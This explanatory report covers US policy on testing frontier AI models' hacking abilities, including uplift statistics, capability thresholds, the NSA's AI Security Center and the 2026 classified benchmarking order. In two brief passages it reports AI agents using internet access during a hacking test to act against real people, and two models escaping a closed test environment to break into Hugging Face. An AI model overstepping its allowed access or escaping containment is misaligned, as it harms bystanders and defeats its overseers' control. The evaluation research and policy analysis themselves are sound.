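Uplift studies have the same problem with small numbers, and people are harder to get than computer time. In another invented example, testers recruit 40 novices and give each the same hacking task. Of the 20 who work without the model, 4 finish, compared with 11 of the 20 who have it. The success rate rises from 20% to 55%, an uplift of 35 percentage points.

That sounds like a dangerous model. But with so few people, chance could account for much of the difference. The standard error is

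√(0.20 × 0.80 / 20 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 20) ≈ 0.143

or about 14 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 28 points either way, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 7 to 63. The testers can be fairly confident that the model helps. They can't say whether it is a minor convenience or turns most beginners into competent intruders.

With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 26 to 44 points. That would answer the question much better, but testers would have to recruit and supervise 400 novices. If the task itself were classified, every novice would need a clearance. The NSA has plenty of cleared people who know how to hack, but presumably fewer cleared novices who can spare a week.

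Even a large study shows how much a model helps only for the kind of people who took part. Experts might already finish the task nearly every time, so the model could hardly raise their success rate. It might still save them days of work, so a study of experts would do better to measure how long the task takes.

### Where is the line?

A threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or government decides to act, such as by adding safeguards or delaying a release. Most companies in the Frontier Model Forum use some version of two thresholds. A model reaches one if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out a whole attack without human help. But the Forum admits that the industry hasn't agreed on what "significantly" means.

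The invented study shows why this is a problem, because the same results from the same 40 people lead to different conclusions depending on the threshold. If the threshold is an uplift of 5 points, the model is over it, because even the bottom of the interval is higher. If the threshold is 30 points, the best estimate is over it, but the true figure could easily be under. If the threshold is 70 points, the model passes as safe.

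A low threshold will catch harmless models and may keep useful tools from defenders, who need to find the same flaws to fix them, while a high threshold may let a dangerous model through. Testers can say how likely each mistake is, but statistics can't determine which is worse, so someone also has to decide that.

A model reaches OpenAI's top level, "Critical", if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The British institute thought the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached this level. That seems reasonable, since the testers had planted no route for the models to find. But the level is defined more by a description than by a number, so a lot depends on the judgement of whoever decides which targets are hardened.

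The Forum says that companies' frameworks also generally don't address how well-resourced hacking groups might use a model, even though such groups could do the most harm. An intelligence agency would presumably care a great deal about these groups, so AISC may need a different threshold from the companies'. The threshold that the White House called for in June 2026 is classified, so outsiders can't compare it with the companies' thresholds.

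### Rapid or thorough?

NSM-25 called for "rapid" tests, and the British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its safety report on the model on 17 November. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each would have taken more than a week back to back, so the institute presumably ran several at once. At the median price, all twelve would have cost about $2,000.

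But the institute could do this only because it had already spent five months building the range. It didn't publish the results until two weeks after OpenAI's report. Because of the set-up error, it will have to test separately next time whether a model can break in from outside and what it can do once inside.

Extra computers speed up the attempts, but testing still needs skilled people. When the AI Security Institute used AI models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results. Testers in a hurry will tend to rely on existing automated tests, where models reach near-maximum scores soonest.

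One compromise is to run quick tests on every model and save the expensive ones for models that do well. The Frontier Model Forum suggests something similar, first checking how much computing went into training a model and then comparing the model with an existing reference model. The risk is that a quick test misses an ability the model has. The model in the first invented example would fail five attempts in a row 59% of the time, and the testers might never test it further.

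The results of thorough testing can be out of date by the time it ends, because developers keep changing their models. A three-month test of the April version of Mythos would have ended after Anthropic had improved the model.

Accidents can also slow testing. In August 2026 the British institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest tests while it tightened controls, and by 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A sealed-off classified network would make such an accident less likely, but the model would also lack tools that a real attacker has, so the test might underestimate its hacking ability.

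### What could classified testing add?

No public document describes what AISC's tests contain, so the possible benefits below are inferences from what the public tests lack and what the NSA probably has.

The agency could build realistic copies of sensitive networks, whereas Zero Energy imitates an invented company and is smaller than most corporate networks. The NSA helps to protect military and intelligence systems, so it knows how people set them up, including the old equipment and the shortcuts. A good copy would show whether a model could get into the kind of network that matters most to the government, without anyone having to test the model on the government's working systems. It would also show a foreign spy how those networks are set up, which is a good reason to classify it.

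Undisclosed flaws could be even more useful. An agency that breaks into foreign networks probably knows of some flaws that the software's makers don't. The agency could give a model the software and see whether the model finds them. This would solve the scoring problem with discovery tests, because the testers would know there was something to find, and the model couldn't have read the answer during training. If the model succeeded, the NSA would also learn that other people with the same model could find the flaw, and that it might be time to tell the software's makers.

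The NSA also knows things about how foreign hackers work that private testers don't. If it knew that a foreign service spent most of its time on one tedious stage of each operation, AISC could test whether a model speeds up that stage. A model with a mediocre general score might help that service more than a model with a brilliant score that is only good at things the service can already do. Caleb Withers makes a similar case for classified tests, arguing that governments hold much of the specialised data.

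Finally, secret test questions stay out of training data. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 suggests how much this can matter, although the example is about programming, not hacking. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public programming test, 12 points behind Opus 4.8, but only 42% on a private test that CAISI wrote, 19 points behind. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

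CAISI kept its test questions clean by not publishing them, without classifying anything. The need for clean questions is therefore a weak argument for moving the work to an intelligence agency. The case for classified tests depends on the network designs, the flaws and the intelligence about adversaries, which the government would have to keep secret anyway.

### What does it cost?

The drawbacks of classification are also partly inferred, but most follow from how the public testers work. Classified tests need staff who understand both AI models and hacking and have a security clearance. AISC has an advantage over a civilian office because the NSA employs so many hackers. But even the British institute, which has been testing models since 2023, brought in a private security firm, SpecterOps, to help build Zero Energy. The NSA could do the same only with contractors it had cleared.

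Getting the computing power is harder. CAISI reached the American models through cloud services and ran GLM-5.2 on rented servers with some of the most advanced AI chips. To keep its questions off a company's servers, AISC would need similar chips inside a secure facility, and to get results quickly, it would need enough of them to run many attempts at once.

The NSA would also need the model. If a company handed over the weights of an unreleased model, the NSA would have to guard them at least as carefully as the company does, because a stolen copy could never be recovered. The company's engineers know best how to run the model, but without clearances they might not be able to help. If the model were set up poorly, the tests would draw out less of its ability, and a dangerous model might look harmless.

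CAISI guards against this problem by first reproducing some of the developer's published scores. AISC could do the same with public tests before moving on to the secret ones.

No outside researcher could repeat the classified part, however. The British institute disclosed the set-up error in Zero Energy, so any reader can take it into account. In early July, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, and its joint assessment with the British later that month gave 24%. An outside researcher can notice this small difference, which may come from a change in set-up, and download the model and the test to investigate. If AISC made a set-up error, only people with the right clearance could catch it, and many of them would work for the NSA.

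## Is the 2024 order still in force, and what does the Center rest on now?

The 2024 order, NSM-25, is no longer in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which did not repeat the instruction to test how far AI models could speed up cyberattacks. The Center survived because Congress had written it into law in December 2024. The law gives it defensive duties, such as advising on how to protect AI systems, and lets the NSA's director decide what other work it does.

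### How the task ended

NSM-25 stayed in force when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, because the order had only told officials to draft the memorandum. AISC therefore kept its testing task for another sixteen months. Trump could have ended the task at any time, since a president can cancel an earlier president's memorandum without Congress's approval.

He did so in section 3(f) of NSPM-11. In the text published by the White House, that section is a single sentence that "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The memorandum doesn't list the associated guidance. The guidance presumably includes the rules that agencies wrote to carry out NSM-25, so any internal instructions to AISC that relied on the 2024 task probably lapsed too.

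The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". That criticism hardly applies to the hacking tests, which didn't stop any agency from adopting AI. The task may have been dropped only because the rest of the document was. But three days earlier Trump had signed EO 14409, which ordered a classified benchmarking process for AI models' cyber abilities, so the White House probably thought it already had a replacement.

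The rescission removed the duty to have tests, but it did not require AISC to stop testing or discard any tests it had built. It also seems to have ended the NSA's yearly reports on its work under NSM-25. The first was due in July 2025, and the second would have been due in July 2026, about six weeks after Trump signed the new memorandum, NSPM-11. The new memorandum has no matching yearly report to the President, but it calls for a new policy on AI in national security systems that must include reporting requirements.

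All this applies only to the public text. NSM-25 had a classified annex, and section 3(d) of NSPM-11 called for a new one within 90 days to deal with "sensitive national security issues". The new annex could contain an instruction much like the old one without outsiders knowing.

### What NSPM-11 asks of the NSA

NSPM-11 is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster and making sure they can rely on it. AISC appears once, in section 4(c), which requires the NSA's director, "through the AI Security Center", to join the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence in forming partnerships with willing companies to protect the country's most advanced AI.

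The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, helping companies vet their staff, improving data center security, and joint research that companies can't do alone. They are also meant to protect against distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, without needing to steal its weights.

Section 4(c) also allows joint red-team exercises. For example, NSA hackers might pose as a foreign intelligence service and try to copy a company's best model from its servers. They would learn a great deal about the company's defences, but not necessarily anything about how well the model itself can hack, which was the subject of the 2024 task.

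Under the memorandum, AISC is one of several participants in one set of partnerships, and section 4(c) gives it no authority over the other departments or the companies. Small Wars Journal, an online publication on military affairs, overstated this role a little when it interpreted the memorandum as formally placing AISC at the center of AI defence.

The other relevant provisions name the NSA's director, not AISC. Section 5(f) requires the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA's director) and the Director of National Intelligence to produce standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security work. This sounds closer to the old task, but the section is in a part of the memorandum called "Building Capacity for AI Adoption", and the methods must include ways to check that high-security AI systems meet requirements and keep working.

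Suppose an intelligence agency wants to use a model to translate intercepted messages. Under section 5(f), testers would presumably check whether the translations are accurate, whether the model leaks secret material, and whether a cleverly worded message can make it misbehave. Under the 2024 task, they would have tested how much the same model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network. A model that did very well on the first tests could still show an alarming ability to help hackers.

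Section 5(f) is broad enough that the NSA could include hacking tests, but the public text does not require it to.

Section 4(b) calls for a plan to give national security agencies enough computing power. Two White House offices lead this work and must coordinate with several officials, including the NSA's director. The plan should include secure facilities for advanced AI and an "AI test range for national security use cases", if Congress provides the money. Such a range could make it easier to find enough AI chips inside a secure building. But the section calls only for a plan, and the memorandum doesn't specify what the range would test or who would run it.

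Two more provisions rely on the director's powers as National Manager for national security systems. The director must help draw up a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with baseline security practices, and help start exchanges through which agencies can share data and models. A week later, in NSPM-12, the White House set out the National Manager's powers, including the power to issue an emergency directive telling the head of an agency to take any lawful action needed to protect a national security system from a serious threat. If a model running on a classified network had a dangerous flaw, the director could presumably order the agency to disconnect it. That power covers the government's own systems and gives the NSA no say over whether a company releases a model to the public.

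### How much really changed?

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes somewhat different views of the change from two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that Biden's framework sent frontier model testing through NIST on a voluntary basis, while Trump's brings testing "in-house" and makes reliability a condition of the contract. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" in the policies that affect national security agencies.

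Nguyen's contrast is useful but slightly oversimplified. NSM-25 had already given the NSA and the Energy Department their own classified tests to run, so some testing was in-house from the start. The bigger difference is the purpose of the testing. Biden wanted to know what a model might do in the wrong hands, whoever bought it, while the focus under NSPM-11 is whether a model will work safely for the government as a customer. This fits Nguyen's own description of the new standard, under which the government wants systems it can test before use, monitor while they run and cut off when something goes wrong.

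Horowitz is probably right about the rules for the government's own use of AI, which is his main subject. Both presidents wanted human commanders to remain responsible for what AI systems do. But his judgement doesn't apply to AISC, because the public text no longer includes its most unusual task.

### When the work was due

The classified annex and the computing roadmap were due on 3 September 2026, 90 days after Trump signed the memorandum. The partnerships, testing methods and joint risk strategy were due on 3 October, 120 days after the signing.

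It is hard for an outsider to check whether these deadlines are met. The annex is secret, and a partnership can begin without an announcement. The testing methods go first to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director for review, and the NSA and its partners have to publish them only "where appropriate".

The only trace of the roadmap is in NSPM-12, where Trump told the committee that sets rules for national security systems to coordinate a report on secure cloud services with the roadmap. So the White House was building other work around the roadmap in June, though this doesn't show that anybody completed the roadmap.

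AISC's guidance on AI control incidents came out on 20 October, 17 days after the second deadline. It is not a standard method for testing models, and its timing alone is weak evidence that it resulted from NSPM-11.

### How Congress put the Center into law

General Nakasone created AISC by an administrative decision that a later director could have reversed. In June 2024 members of Congress proposed to give the Center a basis in law and a much more ambitious job. Under section 505 of their bill, preserved in AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), the Center would have run a research test-bed, a secure computing environment where outside researchers could study the security of AI models at a subsidised price.

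Some of those models would have been proprietary, owned by companies that kept the weights private, and those companies would have had to consent. The bill required the NSA's director to encourage them to do so, possibly through incentives in government contracts. The director also had to let researchers publish their findings, except where this would reveal classified or proprietary information, and AISC had to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute at NIST.

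The proposal became law in a much smaller form. Congress included the Center as section 6504 of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* but left out the test-bed, access to proprietary models and coordination with the institute. Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions* reported in December 2024 that the intelligence act had passed as part of the yearly defence act.

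Section 6504 required the director to establish AISC within 90 days, although the Center had already existed for more than a year. The section gave it two specific functions. One is to develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", which the law defines as techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or learning to manipulate it, in order to undermine its security. The other is to promote secure adoption of AI among managers of national security systems and defence companies.

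Neither function involves testing a model's ability to attack others. But the law also allows "such other functions as the Director considers appropriate", which probably lets AISC run such tests without a presidential order. The director could ask the Center to test a downloadable Chinese model, for example. Nothing in section 6504 would stop the director from giving the work to another part of the agency instead, or deciding that nobody should do it.

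The law protects the Center's existence better than its work. A president could cancel NSM-25 with a short order but could not abolish AISC that way. The director can't close AISC until three years after the act became law, in December 2027 at the earliest. At least six months before closing it, the director must also send the congressional intelligence committees a report explaining the decision, including how effective the Center has been and where its resources would go.

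Section 6504 also puts AISC "within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center". This could complicate the reorganisation that General Rudd began in September 2026, which left that center's future unclear. The law restricts closing AISC but does not mention moving it. Rudd might argue that the location requirement applied only when the NSA set AISC up, while a member of Congress could reasonably reply that the location was part of the instruction. The simplest solution would be to ask Congress to amend the section.

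### The guidance that Congress ordered in 2025

A year later the U.S. Congress (2025) added a third specific function. Section 6601 of the defence act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires security guidance on protecting AI technologies from theft by hostile states. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes this as a new task for the Center, which it says received its "statutory footing" in the previous year's act.

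The guidance must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, especially those a foreign state could use for theft or sabotage. It must also identify which parts of the supply chain and of a model's development would help such a state if it gained access. Finally, it must set out ways to detect attacks and recover from them. For an AI company, this might mean advice on who can copy a model's weights, which suppliers can reach the computers that train it, and what to do after finding an intruder.

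The director may work with other agencies, researchers and companies on "artificial intelligence model safety and security", and may provide them with computing resources. This is the closest either law comes to model testing. The collaboration is optional for everyone involved, and its purpose is to help write the guidance.

Section 6601 sets no deadline. The director must publish the guidance but can do so at classified or unclassified levels, so a version that only cleared readers can see would apparently satisfy the law.

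Congress did order tests of AI models in the same act, but it gave the work to other offices. Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer, or another official chosen by the Director of National Intelligence, to set testing standards for common uses such as translation and recognising objects in images. Section 1533 creates a Defense Department team to assess models that the department develops or buys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Both sections, like section 5(f) of NSPM-11, are mainly about whether a tool is good enough for the government to use.

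### What the Senate's 2027 bill would add

The test-bed has returned in Section 704 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, which would require AISC to offer one to companies and university researchers. Most of the wording is the same as in 2024, including the subsidy, the companies' consent and the right to publish. But the new bill specifically mentions "pre-deployment testing", or testing a model before its release.

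Under this bill, a university team might ask to study whether an unreleased model can find flaws in internet router software. If the developer agreed, AISC would let the team use the model in a secure environment, and the team could publish whatever wasn't classified or commercially secret. This would give outsiders at least some way to examine models alongside the NSA, which a purely classified test doesn't.

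Another new passage comes closer to the 2024 task than anything in the enacted laws. It would require the director to share guidance with developers, based on the pre-release tests, about threats to their models and about foreign actors' ability to use the models for "computer network exploitation campaigns", which means breaking into networks to collect information. To give useful guidance on such campaigns, someone would have to find out how much the model helps an intruder. Companies could choose whether to follow the guidance, as they could under NSM-25.

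The bill has two drafting errors. It would require the director to use computing resources provided under section 5.2 of Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked sixteen months before the committee sent the bill to the Senate. It would also renumber the list of AISC's functions as if Congress had not changed the list in 2025, leaving two paragraphs with the number 4. The committee seems to have adapted the 2024 text without fully updating it. Both errors are easy to fix, but the first leaves it unclear where the computing power would come from. The committee put its spending figures in a classified annex, so the public can't see whether it set aside money for the test-bed.

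Section 701 would also have AISC run a three-year pilot programme for sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies that supply the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. The Center could warn a developer, for example, that a foreign group was using its model to plan intrusions or was trying to distil it. The programme could not set standards for how companies develop AI, and the public could not use freedom of information requests to obtain what the companies told the government.

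The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also explains section 710, which gives the NSA's director a related task without naming AISC. The director would review the government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret, to see if it can handle flaws in AI. The review matters to the NSA because the agency may want to use secret flaws to test models.

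The Senate Intelligence Committee approved the bill in May by 14 votes to 3 (Senator Warner's office, *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). It issued its report on 5 August. The House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill on 20 July (Vance, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*, 2026). The two chambers would have to agree on one text before it could become law.

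The last two intelligence acts became law as part of the yearly defence act, so this one may well do the same. Both chambers had defence bills for 2027 by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of their November spending bill, still referred to the defence act by its bill number, which suggests that it had not yet become law. The 2024 test-bed got about as far as this one before Congress dropped it, so AISC may not get the job this time.

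| Instrument | Names AISC or only the NSA? | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, subsection 3.3(f)(ii) | AISC | Classified tests of AI models' offensive cyber abilities | Rescinded on 5 June 2026 |
| Intelligence act for 2025, section 6504 | AISC | Guidance on attacks against AI systems, and promotion of secure adoption | In force |
| Defence act for 2026, section 6601 | Adds to AISC's functions, but gives the duties to the NSA's director | Guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states | In force, with no deadline |
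| NSPM-11, section 4(c) | AISC | Partnerships with willing companies to protect leading AI | In force, due 3 October 2026 |
| NSPM-11, section 5(f) | Only the NSA | Standard methods for testing AI in national security work | In force, due 3 October 2026 |
| NSPM-11, section 4(b) | Only the NSA, in a supporting role | A computing roadmap that should include an AI test range | In force, due 3 September 2026 |
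| NSPM-11, section 3(d) | Neither | A classified annex | In force, due 3 September 2026 |
| S. 4615, section 701 | AISC | A three-year pilot for sharing threat intelligence with AI companies | Bill, reported to the Senate |
| S. 4615, section 704 | AISC | A research test-bed, including tests of models before release | Bill, reported to the Senate |

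## How does the classified benchmarking ordered in June 2026 work?

Executive Order 14409 created a process with three main steps. Government testers measure how good an AI model is at hacking. The NSA's director decides whether it is good enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other chosen organisations. Taking part is voluntary. The tests and the threshold are classified, and the White House has also kept the rules for taking part private. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from anonymous sources.

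### The tests and the threshold

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the work to the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The Defense Department had to act through the NSA's director, and Homeland Security through the head of CISA. The three departments had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, and had to consult the White House chief of staff, the President's science adviser and the Commerce Department.

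Paragraph (a) required them to "develop and maintain" a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to every model so they can compare scores. The order doesn't describe the tasks. Requiring them to maintain the process is sensible because models have quickly become too capable for other hacking tests.

The 2026 order is in one way broader than the job AISC got in 2024, which was to measure how far models could speed up attacks "if misused". It covers what a model can do, whoever is using it, so it could include an AI agent that breaks into a system without anybody asking it to.

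The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order doesn't define the term further. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn its model's score but isn't entitled to it.

### What does the NSA's director decide?

The next sentence of paragraph (a) is probably the most important in the section: "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". The director must first consult the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. However, it is unclear which determination the sentence refers to.

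Grammatically, it should be the threshold, because the previous sentence tells the agencies to "determine the threshold" and doesn't mention determining anything else. But reporters have mostly taken this sentence to be about individual models. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) said the director would decide which models may enter the government's pre-release evaluations. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) said the director decides which systems meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concluded that the director does both, and criticised the combination.

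The Federation's reading is probably right. Somebody has to decide whether each model is over the threshold, and the order doesn't name anyone else to do it. "Such a determination" also sounds like a decision made repeatedly, as designations would be. The best argument against this reading is that paragraph (b) lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, when the drafters could easily have named the director.

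How much this matters depends on whether the threshold is a score or a description. Anyone who can see the results can apply a score, such as 60 out of 100, so the power lies mainly with whoever chooses the number. With a description, such as "can break into well-defended networks", an official has to judge each model, and another official might well reach a different answer.

On either reading, the director has to consult the other officials but doesn't need their agreement. The order provides no appeal for a developer who disagrees. It also includes the usual statement that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government in court.

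### Which part of the NSA does the work?

The order names the NSA's director but not AISC. The omission looks deliberate, or at least not due to ignorance of the Center, because NSPM-11 named AISC three days later when it ordered partnerships with AI companies. The director seems free to assign the benchmarking to any part of the agency.

AISC is an obvious candidate to do the testing. It had orders to build similar tests by February 2025, and any tests it made would be a natural starting point. The Congressional Research Service also describes AISC's partnerships under NSPM-11 as supporting the goals of EO 14409, although those partnerships are about protecting AI from theft and attack. But the agency's professional hackers could also do the testing, as could the AI mission center that General Rudd is reportedly setting up.

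The AI Security Center may well be running the tests, but no public document shows that it is. The Center's page on the NSA website doesn't mention the benchmarking ordered in June 2026. When the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, discussed access to AI models at a conference on 27 August, Defense One's account of his remarks referred only to the NSA as a whole.

### What can a developer do?

Paragraph (b) told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is still developing counts as covered. If the model does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect the model from leaks, theft and dishonest staff. The order also calls for requirements on how the government uses the model. These could be important because the NSA breaks into foreign networks, and a company might agree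 to a safety test without wanting the agency to use its unreleased model for espionage.

Under the order, the 30 days run until the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though some accounts describe them as a period before public release. The word "other" suggests that the government counts itself as the first trusted partner. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else gets it, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

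The company and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of promoting "secure innovation" and making critical infrastructure safer. For example, a power company with early access could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before criminals had an equally good tool. Section 2 of the order separately directs CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. The section also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the fixing of software flaws.

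The order has no criteria for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Without them, a bank that was left out could not tell whether it had failed a security check or been overlooked. A similar problem had already arisen in June, when the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to GovCon Wire, the department did not specify how many partners there were or how it chose them.

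### How voluntary is it?

Under paragraph (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A company could ignore the whole process and release a model far above the threshold without breaking any rule in the section. A bad test result does not give the NSA's director power to stop a release either.

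Trump may have given up less in this paragraph than it seems. An article in Just Security, a publication on law and national security, argued that he would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to impose a licence lawfully. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) noted that section 3 rules out "an FDA for AI", a regulator like the one that approves new medicines in the United States, but builds the benchmark that such a regulator would need.

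Paragraph (c) also limits only section 3, and the government has other powers. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both off the market. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. According to a source in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026), the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI got approval for the broad launch on 8 July.

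The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these events as proof that the programme is voluntary "in name only". The more conservative Foundation for American Innovation had already reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). This conclusion is hard to dispute as a description of June. It is less clearly true of the framework itself, because the agencies hadn't finished it by then and the export controls didn't depend on section 3. But any company deciding in the autumn whether to volunteer knew what had happened to Anthropic, and would probably have found it hard to refuse.

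### What changed after the May draft?

Plans for the order had leaked in May. At the time, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Late that month, after AI companies objected, Trump declined to sign a version of the order, saying he didn't want to hurt American competitiveness.

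Politico published that draft on 22 May. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the order Trump signed on 2 June as "nearly identical" to it. The draft already included the classified benchmark, the covered frontier models and the trusted partners. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* identifies the most significant change as the requested review period, which was cut from up to 90 days in the draft to up to 30 in the signed order.

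Companies had argued that a 90-day review would slow their releases, and OpenAI's release dates support that argument. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, on 3 September. A full 90-day review of Astra would have had to begin before GPT-5.6's broad release.

Testers lost two-thirds of their time. The remaining 30 days are still plenty for automated tests, since the British AI Security Institute put GPT-6.2 Astra through its hardest cyber range in four days. But 30 days is tight for an uplift study with hundreds of volunteers, unless the testers have recruited them in advance. The Congressional Research Service says possible gaps in the scheme include a review too short to identify risks, developers who decline to take part, and a definition of covered models that is too narrow.

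### What is known about the August framework?

On Monday 3 August a White House official said that the agencies had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official mentioned only the framework. The benchmark and the threshold had the same deadline, but the White House does not seem to have confirmed publicly that they were ready.

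The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so observers had expected to see the framework. The official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily share a document widely just because it was unclassified. The decision drew criticism from both parties.

The next day, officials went through the framework with companies in Washington. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) adds Google. Some in the industry told Mitchell they had received little guidance on how the framework would work. Others said this was because the framework would change with the technology.

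Most of the reported terms come from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said a covered frontier model had to be closed-source (the developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework apparently didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The reported definition doesn't quite match the order, which refers only to cyber capabilities and doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. The classified threshold may fill in the details, but a company that hasn't seen it can't easily tell whether its model is covered.

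During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Various officials would take part in the review, which is separate from the director's role in designating models as covered.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Results from a late version apply to what customers will actually get, but the developer has less time to fix anything. Testing at that stage also comes too late to prevent accidents while the company is running the model internally. In July, for example, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

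The companies asked to be able to continue A/B testing without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to a Politico report summarised in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different people and compares the results. The exception makes sense for small changes, since a developer could hardly wait 30 days to try out each one. But a company could also use such tests to give many people an unreviewed model, and outsiders can't tell whether the framework prevents this without seeing its text.

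### One model's route through the process

Suppose an American company wants to give its new closed model, Heron, to trusted partners on 1 March 2027. Heron and its dates are invented, but the 30-day period comes from the order.

| Date | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The company asks whether Heron counts as covered | Section 3(b)(i) |
| 11 January | Government testers run the classified benchmark | Section 3(a) |
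| 18 January | The NSA's director consults the other officials and designates Heron a covered frontier model | Section 3(a), if it covers individual models |
| 30 January | The government's 30 days of access begin, with restricted use and a log | Section 3(b)(ii) and Axios' sources |
| 15 February | The company and the government choose a bank, a power company and a router manufacturer as partners | Section 3(b)(iii) |
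| 1 March | The partners get Heron and start looking for flaws in their own systems | Section 3(b) |
| 22 March | The company releases Heron to the public | The company's decision |

The order provides for government access to covered models, but in the second row the testers need access to Heron on 11 January to find out whether it is one. The company might let them use it early, or send its own test results. The government might also count the benchmarking as part of the 30 days, in which case the director would have to decide in February. The order doesn't settle this, though the unpublished framework may.

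Suppose that during testing in February, Heron breaks into a copy of a hospital network in nearly every attempt. The government can show the company the results and ask it to add safeguards or wait. If the company refuses, section 3 gives the government no further options. The Commerce Department might use export controls, as it did with Anthropic, and the company would have to consider that when deciding how to respond.

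If the company planned to publish Heron's weights, Heron would not be a covered frontier model under the reported terms, however well it could hack, so none of this would happen.

### Should open models be exempt?

According to Axios' sources, the framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after release. The practical argument for excluding them is that the most capable open models are often Chinese, and a Chinese company has little reason to lend the NSA an unreleased model. Including open models would therefore mostly add work for American developers such as Nvidia. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

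The exemption doesn't stop the NSA from testing open models after their release, either. Hoefer says restrictions on Chinese models are a separate argument about who may use and buy them. The administration has considered several, including trade restrictions and an advisory from the NSA and the National Cyber Director's office discouraging Americans from using the models.

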